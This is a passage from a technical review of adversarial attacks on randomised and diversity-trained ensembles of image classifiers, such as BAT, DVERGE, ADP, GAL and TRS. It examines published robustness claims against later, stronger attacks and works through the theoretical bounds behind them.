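*Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) proposes another attack on randomised ensembles, the lattice climber. The sets of members form a lattice when ordered by inclusion, and the attack climbs it by moving from a set that one change can fool to a larger such set. At a budget of 0.75, for example, it can move from U alone to U and V.

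### How BAT and other ensembles fared

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested BAT pairs of ResNet-20 networks on three data sets and BAT pairs of ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other data sets.

| Data | Robust member alone, PGD | Robust member alone, ARC | BAT pair, adaptive PGD | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
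| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

On CIFAR-10, switching to ARC cut the pair's accuracy from 61.10% to 40.71%. ARC cut the robust member's accuracy to 42.36% when it was attacked alone, so the pair is less than 2 points worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the gap at about 5 points because they compare the pair's accuracy under ARC with the single network's 45.66% under PGD. On four other kinds of network, ARC left the pair's CIFAR-10 accuracy 14 to 15 points lower than adaptive PGD did.

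Simple arithmetic would have ruled out the higher figure without a new attack. Suppose the ensemble uses its robust member with probability $a$ and its other member the rest of the time. Suppose also that the robust member withstands attack on a share $r$ of the images, and that the attacker can fool the other member on every image. On images where the robust member withstands attack, the attacker fools the other member, which leaves an expected accuracy of $a$. On the remaining images, the attacker fools whichever member the ensemble uses more often, which leaves at most the smaller of $a$ and $1-a$. The ensemble's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the larger of $r$ and 50%, whatever $a$ is.

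Plain PGD on each CIFAR-10 member separately gives $r$ = 45.66% for the robust member and 0% for the other. The pair therefore could not have kept more than 50% accuracy under attack, let alone 61.10%.

The same limit shows that ARC misses attacks too. On SVHN, ARC fooled the companion on every image and left the robust member with 49.01% accuracy, so the pair's true robust accuracy is at most 50%. Under ARC, however, the pair scored 52.01%, 3 points more than the single network.

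Random starts and restarts did not help adaptive PGD close the gap. A random start raised the CIFAR-10 pair's measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.80%, and ten restarts raised it to 62.95%. With restarts, the attack keeps the run with the highest expected loss, which may not be the run that causes the most errors. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tried attacking the average logits and attacking a randomly chosen member, and ARC beat both. When the ensemble used the robust member at least 80% of the time, attacking only that member worked better than adaptive PGD. Under ARC, the pair was most robust when it never used the companion.

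The problem also affects ensembles trained by methods other than BAT. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published networks that DVERGE had trained to have different weaknesses and picked each with probability one third. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks made on the others but none of those made on itself. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the ensemble kept 43.36% accuracy under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC. Under ARC, on average fewer than one of the three members classified an attacked image correctly, so a single perturbation often fooled two or three members even though attacks on one network rarely transferred to another.

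When Dbouk and Shanbhag instead trained each member adversarially from its own random start, the two attacks gave similar results. The members were all already robust, and the ensemble became somewhat more robust as they added members.

### How much can a random choice gain?

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when drawing at random helps. They define a classifier's adversarial risk $\eta$ as its error rate under the best possible attack, which is 1 minus its true robust accuracy. For two members with risks $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, let $q$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but no single change fools both. Using each member half the time gives a risk of

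$$\frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q}{2}$$

An even split has a lower risk than the better member exactly when $q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better member. No other probabilities give a lower risk than both of these options, because the risk changes linearly with the probabilities on either side of an even split. For example, if both members have a risk of 0.5 and the attacks conflict on a fifth of the inputs ($q = 0.2$), the even split lowers the risk to 0.4.

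BAT does badly on this test because its members are so unequal. For the CIFAR-10 pair, $\eta_1$ is about 0.58 and $\eta_2$ is 1, so attacks would have to conflict on more than 42% of all inputs before the companion helped. Dbouk and Shanbhag also reported a best split of roughly 90% to 10%, but the theorem shows that this split cannot be the unique optimum.

For $M$ members in order of increasing risk, they prove that any random draw has a risk $\eta$ within

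$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta \;\le\; \eta_M$$

If three members have risks of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, the three ratios are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25, so no random draw among them can have a risk below 0.25. The risk could reach this limit only if attacks on different members conflicted on almost every input, which is unlikely because attacks transfer between members.

The upper bound means that an ensemble that picks a member at random is never worse than its worst member. An ensemble that averages logits can be. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two inputs and two linear members. Each member is right on a different input by a small margin and wrong on the other by a large one, so the average is wrong on both.

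The lower bound also limits ensembles in which only one member has any robustness. The other members all have a risk of 1, so the ensemble can beat its robust member only if $1/M$ is below $\eta_1$. Dbouk and Shanbhag state that BAT violates this condition. It does in their CIFAR-10 test with an $\ell_2$ budget, where $\eta_1$ is about 0.39 and the ensemble would need at least three members, but not in the $\ell_\infty$ test, where $\eta_1$ is 0.58 and two members could in principle be enough.

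With two classes and an attacker who is not penalised for changes, some fixed rule built from the same members always does at least as well as a random draw. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn member outputs +1, and consider the rule that outputs +1 when $h(x) \ge t$. On an input of class +1, the attacker defeats this rule if he can push $h$ below $t$. If $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that he can do so equals the highest error probability he can cause in the random draw. The same holds for class −1. The draw's risk is therefore the average of the risks of these rules, and at least one rule must have a risk no higher than that average.

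With two members used equally often, there are only two such rules. The first answers +1 if either member does, and the second answers +1 only if both do. The two classifiers in Meunier and colleagues' example never answer +1 together, so the second rule always answers −1 and has a risk of ½. The first rule has a risk of 1, and the average of the two risks is ¾, the same as the risk of choosing a member by coin toss. A random draw runs only one member on each input, while a fixed rule of this kind has to run them all, so for two classes the saving in computation is the more reliable argument for drawing at random.

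### Training members for a random draw

BARRE, Dbouk and Shanbhag's boosting algorithm for randomised ensembles, is meant to keep every member robust. It trains one network adversarially, then adds members one at a time. Each new member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole randomised ensemble, including itself. BAT leaves the new member out of the attack, which is why that member ends up defenceless.

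BARRE also adjusts the probabilities during training. For two or three members, it only compares a short list of candidates. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that one of ten probability vectors is always optimal for three members. For larger ensembles, it attacks the training images, counts how often each member is wrong and shifts probability away from those that are wrong most often. This procedure converges to the best probabilities if the attack is always the strongest possible, but no practical attack on networks can ensure that.

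The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under ARC, which visits the members of each ensemble in random order. The ensembles have five members, or four for ResNet-18. MRBoost trains ensembles that average their members' outputs, but here the ensemble picks a member at random.

| Defence | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 41.99% | 46.22% | 48.72% |
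| Random draw, members trained independently | 45.77% | 49.57% | 51.43% |
| Random draw, MRBoost members | 46.66% | 48.91% | 51.82% |
| Random draw, BARRE members | 47.35% | 49.91% | 52.13% |

Most of the gain comes from picking at random from several adversarially trained networks. BARRE adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points over independent training. Differences of this size are hard to trust because the random visiting order alone changed the results by up to 1.5 points.

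The members' results suggest that BARRE works by making attacks on different members conflict. The robust accuracies of the five ResNet-20 members ranged from 37.01% to 41.99% and averaged 39.8%. If a single change to an input could always fool every member that the attacker can fool separately, the ensemble's robust accuracy could be no higher than a weighted average of these figures. It was 47.35%, so attacks on the members must often conflict. The independently trained members were stronger, averaging 42.1%, but their ensemble gained less from combining them.

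With four members, BARRE's random draw matched MRBoost's averaging ensemble to within 0.1 points on all three networks and used a quarter of the computation per image. Both ensembles still require training and storing all four members.

Oddly, BARRE works better when it trains on adaptive PGD's attacks than on ARC's. In a test with two ResNet-20 members, training on ARC's attacks gave higher robust accuracy on the training images but much lower robust accuracy on the test images. Dbouk and Shanbhag suspect that what the members learn from ARC's examples does not generalize to new images.

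### Random subsets and repeated attempts

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) presents RESSAP, a defence that trains ten classifiers on different subsets of the input features, with random noise added to the data. For each query, RESSAP picks about a third of the classifiers at random, instead of just one, and adds up their probabilities.

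RESSAP was tested on 600 synthetic data points with ten features. The attack, multi-line search, uses only the predicted labels and finds the decision boundary by binary search. It succeeded every time against a single support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier. Against RESSAP it succeeded 32.49% of the time with random selection and 35.63% without it. On at most 600 points, a difference of 3 percentage points could easily be chance, so the test gives little evidence that random selection helps.

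The attack's binary search also relies on getting the same label each time it submits the same input, although RESSAP can return different ones. An attacker could submit each input several times and use the majority label, but Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues report no test of this.

Expected accuracy, the metric used throughout the research on randomised ensembles, measures performance on a single attempt. If the ensemble draws a new member for each query, an attacker can submit the same input again. An input that fools one of two equally likely members has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. For a spam filter, where one delivered message may be enough for the attacker, an expected accuracy of 50% would offer very little protection.

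## Does training members to differ make the ensemble robust?

Training members to differ helps a little, mostly against very small changes to the input. Four methods published between 2019 and 2021 train the members together and reward them for differing, so that a change that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. In their designers' tests on CIFAR-10, all four looked more robust than ordinary ensembles. Later attacks removed almost all of that robustness in one case and much less of it in another. Without adversarial training, all four fell below 5% accuracy at a perturbation budget close to the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

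### ADP: disagreement about the wrong classes

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains members to differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* that accurate members have to agree on the correct class but can disagree about the others. If an attack then fools two members, they may give different wrong answers, and the correct class may still have the highest average probability.

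Training minimises

$$\sum_m L_m \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar p)\;-\;\beta \log\det(V^\top V)$$

where $L_m$ is member $m$'s loss and $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which grows as they spread over more classes. Each column of $V$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to unit length. With two members, the determinant is $\sin^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between their columns. It is 0 when the members divide their probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 when they give probability to entirely different ones.

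The entropy term is necessary because the determinant depends only on angles. Pang and colleagues prove that without it, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1, leaving no probability for members to distribute differently among the wrong classes. With three members, ten classes and their setting of $\alpha = 2$, the ideal probability of the correct class is about 0.59 by their formula. Each member would then give about 0.14 to each of three wrong classes, and no two members would share a wrong class.

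Pang and colleagues tested three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, ADP kept 48.4% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. At 0.02, the figures were 30.4% and 6.6%. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall, and training took only about 10% longer. But the entropy term alone raised accuracy at 0.01 to 43.2%, so the explicit reward for diversity added only about 5 points of the 25-point gain.

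The attack was also weak. It took ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$ from a random starting point, so no pixel could move more than $\varepsilon$ from there, although crossing the allowed range takes $2\varepsilon$. If the starting points were uniform, pixels would end on average only three quarters of the way from their original values to the edge of the range, even if every step went in the right direction. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the same attack without a random start reduced ADP's accuracy slightly more, to 46.6%.

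*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) included ADP among its thirteen targets. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states, citing that paper, that such ensembles remain "highly non-robust", and its own retest supports this. The table shows the accuracy at 0.01 of three-member ensembles that average their members' probabilities. Each group tested its own copy of the networks.

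| Test | Attack | Ordinary ensemble | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 23.4% | 48.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | PGD, 50 steps, five starts | 1.1% | 9.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | PGD, 500 iterations | not reported | 6.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | AutoAttack | not reported | 1.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | MORA | not reported | 0.3% |

A longer run of ordinary PGD was enough to remove most of the claimed robustness. An attack that leaves an undefended ensemble with 23.4% accuracy, as in the first column, is too weak to measure a defence.

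### GAL: input gradients that point apart

GAL, or gradient alignment loss, aims at the input gradients directly. Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced it in 2019 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. The method penalises the cosine similarity between members' loss gradients,

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2\,\|g_j\|_2}, \qquad g_m = \nabla_x L_m$$

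so that the change that harms one member most will do little harm to another, or even help it.

The more members an ensemble has, the less their gradients can all oppose one another. If $M$ unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $M + M(M-1)c$. This cannot be negative, so $c$ is at least $-1/(M-1)$. Two members can have exactly opposite gradients, but the lowest possible cosine is −0.5 for three members and −0.14 for eight, which is close to a right angle. At this limit, the gradients sum to zero when scaled to unit length, which makes the ensemble hard for PGD to attack even if adversarial examples exist nearby.

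Yu and colleagues cite the GAL paper's own figure of 56.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.01, for eight members whose probabilities are averaged. Yang and colleagues trained their own copies with the recommended settings and measured accuracies of 9.3%, 32.2% and 38.8% under PGD for three, five and eight members. MORA, an attack that reweights members as it runs, reduced accuracy to 0.5%, 16.1% and 27.4% on the networks that Yu and colleagues tested.

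Yang and colleagues also found that GAL left some members vulnerable to the same attacks. In an ensemble of three, more than 80% of the adversarial examples made on one particular member fooled another at a budget of 0.03. An attacker could therefore often fool two of the three members by attacking only that one, and would have little need to fool the third.

### DVERGE: training on each other's weaknesses

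DVERGE uses examples of each member's weaknesses to train the others. To find them, it takes two training images, say a source image $x_s$ of a ship and a target image $x$ of a dog. It then looks for an image $z$ that stays close to the ship but produces nearly the same activity as the dog in one hidden layer of member $j$:

$$z_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

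Here $f_j^{\,l}$ is the output of layer $l$ before its activation function. A person still sees a ship, but member $j$ tends to see a dog. Every other member $i$ then trains to call $z_j$ a ship by minimising

$$\sum_{j \ne i} L_i(z_j, y_s)$$

where $y_s$ is the source image's label. The members take turns, each making one update on the images produced from all the others.

Yang and colleagues first considered maximising each member's loss on $z_j$ with the dog's label, but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Training the members to predict the ship's label instead gives them a target they can reach. Unlike adversarial training, DVERGE never trains a member on attacks against itself, so a member can keep its own weaknesses as long as the others do not share them. This preserves accuracy on unaltered images but saves little time. Training three networks took 10.5 hours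 with DVERGE, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training, 7.5 for GAL, 2 for ADP and 1 for ordinary training.

DVERGE's main claim was that adversarial examples rarely transfer between its members. In a three-member ensemble, at a perturbation budget of 0.03, 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. DVERGE was also the strongest of the diversity methods in the white-box tests. At a budget of 0.01, its accuracy was 37.4% with three members, 47.7% with five and 56.5% with eight.

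MORA lowered those results by an amount that depended on the size of the ensemble. With averaged probabilities, accuracy under MORA was 25.3% for three members, 39.5% for five and 55.6% for eight. The eight-member result is within a point of the one Yang and colleagues reported, so their evaluation of the large ensemble was nearly right at this budget.

### TRS: different directions and smoother losses

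*TRS* (2021) objects that gradients at right angles are not enough. Two members can have such gradients at almost every point and still have decision boundaries that lie close together, if the boundaries are jagged. The proposed training method, transferability reduced smooth training, therefore adds two penalties for every pair of members:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(g_i,g_j)| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta}\Big(\|\nabla L_i(\hat x)\|_2 + \|\nabla L_j(\hat x)\|_2\Big)$$

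The absolute value of the cosine is smallest when the gradients are at right angles. GAL's plain cosine favours opposite gradients, which would make two members respond to the same change in opposite ways. The second penalty is similar to the gradient penalties for single models, but stricter. An inner search finds the nearby point $\hat x$ where the gradients are largest, and training reduces them there.

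The argument for combining the two penalties rests on an upper bound on transfer. Suppose an attacker wants two models, $F$ and $G$, to give an image the same chosen wrong class. The probability that a change of $\ell_2$ size at most $\varepsilon$ achieves this, on an image that both models originally classified correctly, is no more than

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

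provided the denominator is positive. The numerator adds the two models' average losses on unaltered data. $B$ is the largest gradient norm, $S$ is the largest cosine between the two loss gradients and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradients can change. $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen class.

In this bound, the size of the gradients matters more than their direction. The square root is the cosine of the angle between either gradient and the direction halfway between them. For perpendicular gradients it is 0.71, so a step in the halfway direction keeps 71% of its effect on each model. Changing the gradients from parallel to perpendicular lowers the bracket from 2 to 1.71, which has the same effect as shrinking $B$ by 15%. If the average losses are 0.1 each, $\ell_{\min}$ = 4, $\varepsilon B$ = 1 and $\beta\varepsilon^2$ = 0.5, the bound is 13.3%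 for parallel gradients and 11.2% for perpendicular ones. Halving the size of parallel gradients lowers it to 8%.

The bound is also hard to apply to real models. *TRS* defines $\ell_{\min}$ over every possible input, including genuine images of the attacker's chosen class. A good model's loss on those images is close to zero, so the denominator is negative and the bound is uninformative unless one leaves them out.

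The experiments support the emphasis on smoothness. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.02 for the one-step attack and 0.01 for PGD.

| Training penalty | One-step attack, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Less aligned gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| Less aligned gradients, plus smaller gradients at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% |
| Less aligned gradients, plus smaller gradients nearby (TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% |

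Without smoothness, the ensemble resisted a single-step attack of twice the size but failed completely under PGD, which suggests gradient masking. TRS had 50.5% accuracy under PGD, against 37.1% for DVERGE, 9.0% for ADP and 8.3% for GAL in the same experiment. At a perturbation size of 0.02, TRS's accuracy fell to 15.1%.

The later retest of TRS is less informative than the others. No trained networks were available, so Yu and colleagues trained their own with the official code. Their three-member ensemble classified only 70% of unaltered images correctly. At a perturbation size of 0.01, its accuracy was 19.7% before MORA was applied, compared with the published 50.5%, and MORA reduced it to 7.6%. MORA therefore accounts for 12 of the 43 points between the two studies' results, and the other 31 come from differences between the networks or the earlier tests. The original TRS networks may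 have been more robust than the retest implies, but nobody has shown how accurate they would be against MORA.

### How much was left at 0.01 and 0.02

For most of the defences, the drop looks largest under voting. The next table shows eight-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 before and after MORA. The designers of all four methods averaged probabilities, so the starting figures for voting were measured by Yu and colleagues, not claimed by the designers.

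| Defence, eight members, voting | Start, 0.01 | MORA, 0.01 | Start, 0.02 | MORA, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 30.10% | 1.65% | 15.19% | 0.00% |
| GAL | 55.39% | 20.16% | 9.36% | 1.90% |
| DVERGE | 56.85% | 46.10% | 18.15% | 11.47% |
| TRS | 17.00% | 10.69% | 1.45% | 0.68% |

MORA accounts for only part of these drops. Against ADP at 0.01, a composite attack not specific to ensembles already reduced accuracy to 1.69%. Against GAL, the best rival attack reduced accuracy to 30.35%, and MORA found adversarial examples for another tenth of the images.

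A budget of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255, or 0.031. At 0.02, ADP's accuracy drops to 0%, and GAL and TRS fall below 2%. DVERGE does better with averaged logits, with 60.5% accuracy at 0.01 and 23.3% at 0.02, but it too falls to 4.4% at 0.03. Yu and colleagues attribute DVERGE's relative strength to its use of adversarial examples in training, where the other three methods use explicit penalties instead.

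Other ways of making members differ have not done better. Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021) combined less aligned gradients with a form of dropout, which switches off parts of a network during training, so that members would select different features. Yu and colleagues tested this method among others on CIFAR-100 and report that most of the defences they attacked on that dataset kept little or no accuracy at 0.01. Verma and Swami (2019) had members answer different yes-or-no questions about the image. The ensemble then picks the class whose code word is closest to the string of answers. Yu and colleagues cite the adaptive attacks of Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that this design is not robust either.

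### Why low transfer does not stop a joint attack

DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer between its three members at a budget of 0.03, yet the ensemble kept only 2.2% accuracy under white-box PGD at the same budget. These results are compatible because a transfer test only checks whether the change that best fools one member also fools another. An attacker who knows all the members looks for a change that fools several of them, even if it is not the best change against any single one.

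If two linear members have gradients at a right angle, and $\ell_2$ changes of 0.3 and 0.4 fool them separately, a change of 0.5 can fool both. With a limit just over 0.5, an attack on one member moves the input only along that member's gradient and leaves the other's margin unchanged. Neither attack transfers to the other member, but a joint attack still fools both.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which all the PGD tests above used, perpendicular gradients may add no protection. If two members have gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), fooling both requires no larger a budget than fooling the harder one. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the margins are equal, fooling both requires twice the budget needed to fool one. The cosine between the gradients is zero in both examples, so it can't be used to tell whether diversity makes the ensemble harder to fool.

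Even useful diversity has diminishing returns. Under $\ell_2$, if changes of equal size fool each of $k$ linear members and their gradients are perpendicular, fooling all of them takes a change $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as fooling one. An attacker who must fool four members in a vote of eight therefore needs twice the change that fools one. If the ensemble averages logits instead, the attacker needs $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times that change. Real members are not linear, but this calculation agrees with the finding that DVERGE was more robust with averaged logits than with voting. It also suggests why a defence can perform reasonably well against perturbations of size 0.01 and collapse at 0.03. If a very small change fools each member, a change two or three times as large is still small.

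In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, lower transfer went with a weaker ensemble. They trained DVERGE on features from different layers of the network. Training on deeper layers reduced transfer further, while training on shallower ones made each member somewhat robust by itself. The three-member ensemble kept 39.3% accuracy against white-box attacks at 0.01 when trained on features from the first block of layers, but only 31.0% when trained on features from the third. In this experiment, the robustness of the individual members mattered more than their differences.

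Attacks can also transfer easily between two members even when the average transfer rate is low. When Yang and colleagues trained five members with a larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.07, transfer fell between most pairs, but 79% of the adversarial examples made on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% transferred in the other direction. The ensemble's white-box accuracy at 0.01 was 42.3%, compared with 48.9% when the members were trained with 0.05.

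### Do more members make failure exponentially rarer?

A classic argument for ensembles says that they do. If each of $M$ members errs with probability $p$ below one half, and the errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a majority errs to

$$e^{-2M(1/2-p)^2}$$

If each member errs independently with probability $p$ = 0.3, a majority vote is wrong 21.6% of the time with three members and 2.6% with 21. Work on Rashomon sets, which are collections of different models that fit the same data about equally well, revived this argument in 2025. The argument holds only if the members' errors are nearly independent on the same attacked input. It is not enough for them to look independent on ordinary inputs.

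At a perturbation budget of 0.03, an attack on one member of a three-member DVERGE ensemble almost always fools that member, and each of the other two errs on about 5% of the resulting images. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would also err $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%, of the time. A majority vote should then survive about 90% of attacks on images that all the members originally got right. But Yu and colleagues measured 0.00% accuracy for the three-member vote under MORA at this budget, and even ordinary PGD reduced it to 0.2%.

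The calculation fails because it assumes the attacker chose the image without regard to the other members. An attacker tries many changes and keeps one that works. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the majority, about a thousand out of a billion candidates would succeed.

For images the number of candidates is far larger. Moving each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values up or down by the full budget gives $2^{3072}$ possible changes. Suppose that, for each change taken separately, members erred independently with $p$ = 0.3. Summing Hoeffding's bound over all the changes would still give a guarantee only if $2M(0.2)^2$ exceeded $3072 \ln 2$, which takes about 27,000 members. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the exponential formula does not guarantee it.

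Shared weaknesses also set a minimum failure rate. If, for 10% of inputs, a single change can fool every member, an ensemble of any size fails on at least those inputs. Members of ordinary ensembles seem to share most of their weaknesses. Yang and colleagues attacked such ensembles with adversarial examples made on separately trained ensembles, using perturbations of up to 0.01. Accuracy was 9.6% with three members, 9.4% with five and 9.7% with eight.

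### Why adding members weakened one ensemble

Yang and colleagues also combined DVERGE with adversarial training, so that members learn from attacks on themselves as well as on each other. When the ensemble averaged its members' probabilities and the perturbation budget was 0.03, the MORA attack reduced accuracy to 42.65% with three members, 40.75% with five and 39.35% with eight. Accuracy also fell with ensemble size under the other two combination rules. Yu and colleagues concluded that larger ensembles can harm robustness.

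The training objective offers a simpler explanation. Each member minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{j\ne i} L_i(z_j, y_s) \;+\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_i(x_s+\delta, y_s)$$

The sum has one term for every other member, so it grows from two terms to seven as the ensemble grows from three members to eight, while there is still only one adversarial training term. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, larger ensembles put more weight on diversity and less on each member resisting attacks aimed at it. Yang and colleagues give this explanation. When they halved $\lambda$ for eight members, accuracy under large attacks rose and accuracy on unaltered images fell. Restoring the three-member balance would take a $\lambda$ of 2/7, or about 0.29.

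Adversarially trained ensembles without the diversity term showed no such decline. Under Yang and colleagues' PGD attack at 0.03, their accuracy rose only slightly as members were added, from 48.2% with three to 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight.

### What a test at one budget hides

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and which of two defences does better can depend on the budget. The next table shows Yang and colleagues' white-box results for eight members. The last column is the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools the ensemble, calculated here from the area under each curve up to 0.07. The area gives this average because robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that need a perturbation larger than $\varepsilon$. Images that the ensemble already gets wrong count as zero.

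| Training, eight members | Unaltered | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Average attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 0.005 |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.014 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 72.3% | 57.8% | 40.8% | 14.8% | 0.026 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 48.9% | 26.6% | 0.031 |

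At 0.01, adding DVERGE to adversarial training appears to improve both kinds of accuracy. But the combination is 3 points behind plain adversarial training at 0.02 and 8 points behind at 0.03, so a test at a single size could support either recommendation, depending on the size chosen. Whether to use the combination depends on the size of change that the attacker can make and on how much accuracy on unaltered images matters.

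The average perturbation sizes in the last column were measured with PGD, so stronger attacks could lower them. The value for ordinary training is especially rough because nearly all the drop in accuracy happens between the first two measurements, and a straight line between them probably overstates the area under the curve. Even so, the average perturbation needed to fool an ensemble trained with DVERGE alone is less than half that needed after adversarial training.

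A curve of accuracy against perturbation budget can also reveal a failed attack. Yang and colleagues' eight-member ADP ensemble kept 2.5% accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.03 and 0.8% at 0.05, but attacks transferred from other models had already reduced accuracy to 0.4% at 0.02 and zero at 0.03. An attacker who knows the members can submit the transferred images too, so the true white-box accuracy must be zero from 0.03 onwards. The ensemble kept some accuracy under PGD because PGD failed to find adversarial images that existed. A single test at 0.01 would not have revealed this, because the white-box attack was still the stronger of the two at that budget.

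## Can the members' gradients be balanced so that none is an easy target?

Balancing the members' gradients can stop one member with a large gradient from determining the ensemble's averaged output, but it does not make the members equally hard to fool, because their margins still differ. Two published methods add a balancing term to training, but one of these terms, as printed, makes the gradients' sizes more unequal. In their original papers, both methods were tested only against general-purpose attacks.

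### Why varied directions are not enough

Suppose three linear members each have a margin of 1, and their margin gradients are (10, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). The gradients point 120° apart, so every pair has a cosine of −0.5, the lowest value that all three pairs can share. But the first gradient has length 10 and the others have length 2. If the ensemble averages logits, the sum of the margins is $3 + 8\,\delta_1$, and the input change $\delta$ = (−0.375, 0) brings it to zero. The first member's margin is then −2.75, which cancels the other two members' margins of 1.375 each.

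If all three gradients had the same length, they would cancel exactly, so the sum of the margins would stay at 3 whatever the attacker did.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), observed the same problem in trained networks. They trained CIFAR-10 ensembles to have varied gradient directions, without balancing the gradients' sizes, and attacked them with DeepFool. On average, the attack changed the ensemble's answer by fooling between 1.1 and 1.4 members, which was 58% of the members in ensembles of two, 37% in ensembles of three and 34% in ensembles of four.

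### A bound on fooling every member

Dabouei and colleagues' defence, gradient phase and magnitude regularisation (GPMR), starts from a first-order estimate. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score of the predicted class by at least $d$ in each of $k$ members. If all the gradients have length $G$ and every pair meets at the same angle $\varphi$, the smallest change has the $\ell_2$ size

$$\|r\|_2 = \frac{d}{G}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\cos\varphi}}$$

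For three members, this is $d/G$ when the gradients are parallel, $1.73\,d/G$ when they are perpendicular and $2.45\,d/G$ when the cosine is −0.25. It grows without limit as the cosine approaches $-1/(k-1)$, where the gradients cancel and no small step lowers all the scores.

Real gradients differ in length and angle, but the formula still gives a lower bound if $G$ is the length of the largest gradient and $\varphi$ is the smallest angle between any two. A single steep member therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole ensemble.

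(The printed theorem uses the absolute value of each score's change, which would count raising a member's score as a success. For two opposite gradients it would then be false, since one short step changes both scores by $d$. The version here requires every score to fall, as the optimisation problem behind the theorem does.)

The bound assumes that the attacker must fool every member, as he would if the system rejected any input on which the members disagreed. Most ensembles do not work that way. When the gradients are in the best arrangement and the attacker needs only $m$ of the $k$ members, the same formula gives

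$$\frac{d}{G}\sqrt{\frac{m(k-1)}{k-m}}$$

With the best arrangement of gradients, lowering the scores of two members out of three takes a change twice as large as lowering one, compared with 1.41 times as large when the gradients are perpendicular. For three members out of five, the factors are 2.45 and 1.73. The best arrangement therefore helps only modestly against an attack on a majority of members.

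GPMR adds two terms to the members' average classification loss:

$$\lambda_{\text{div}}\,\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\cos(g_i,g_j)+\frac{1}{k-1}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{eq}}\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\big(n_i-\bar n\big)^2$$

$g_i$ is the gradient of member $i$'s score for the class it predicts, $n_i$ is the gradient's length and $\bar n$ is the average length. The direction term pulls the cosine between each pair of gradients towards the lowest value that all pairs can reach together. GAL pushes every cosine towards −1, but the pairs cannot all reach −1 when there are more than two members. Dabouei and colleagues blame this for GAL's unstable training. Across ten runs, GAL's error rate had a standard deviation of up to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for GPMR.

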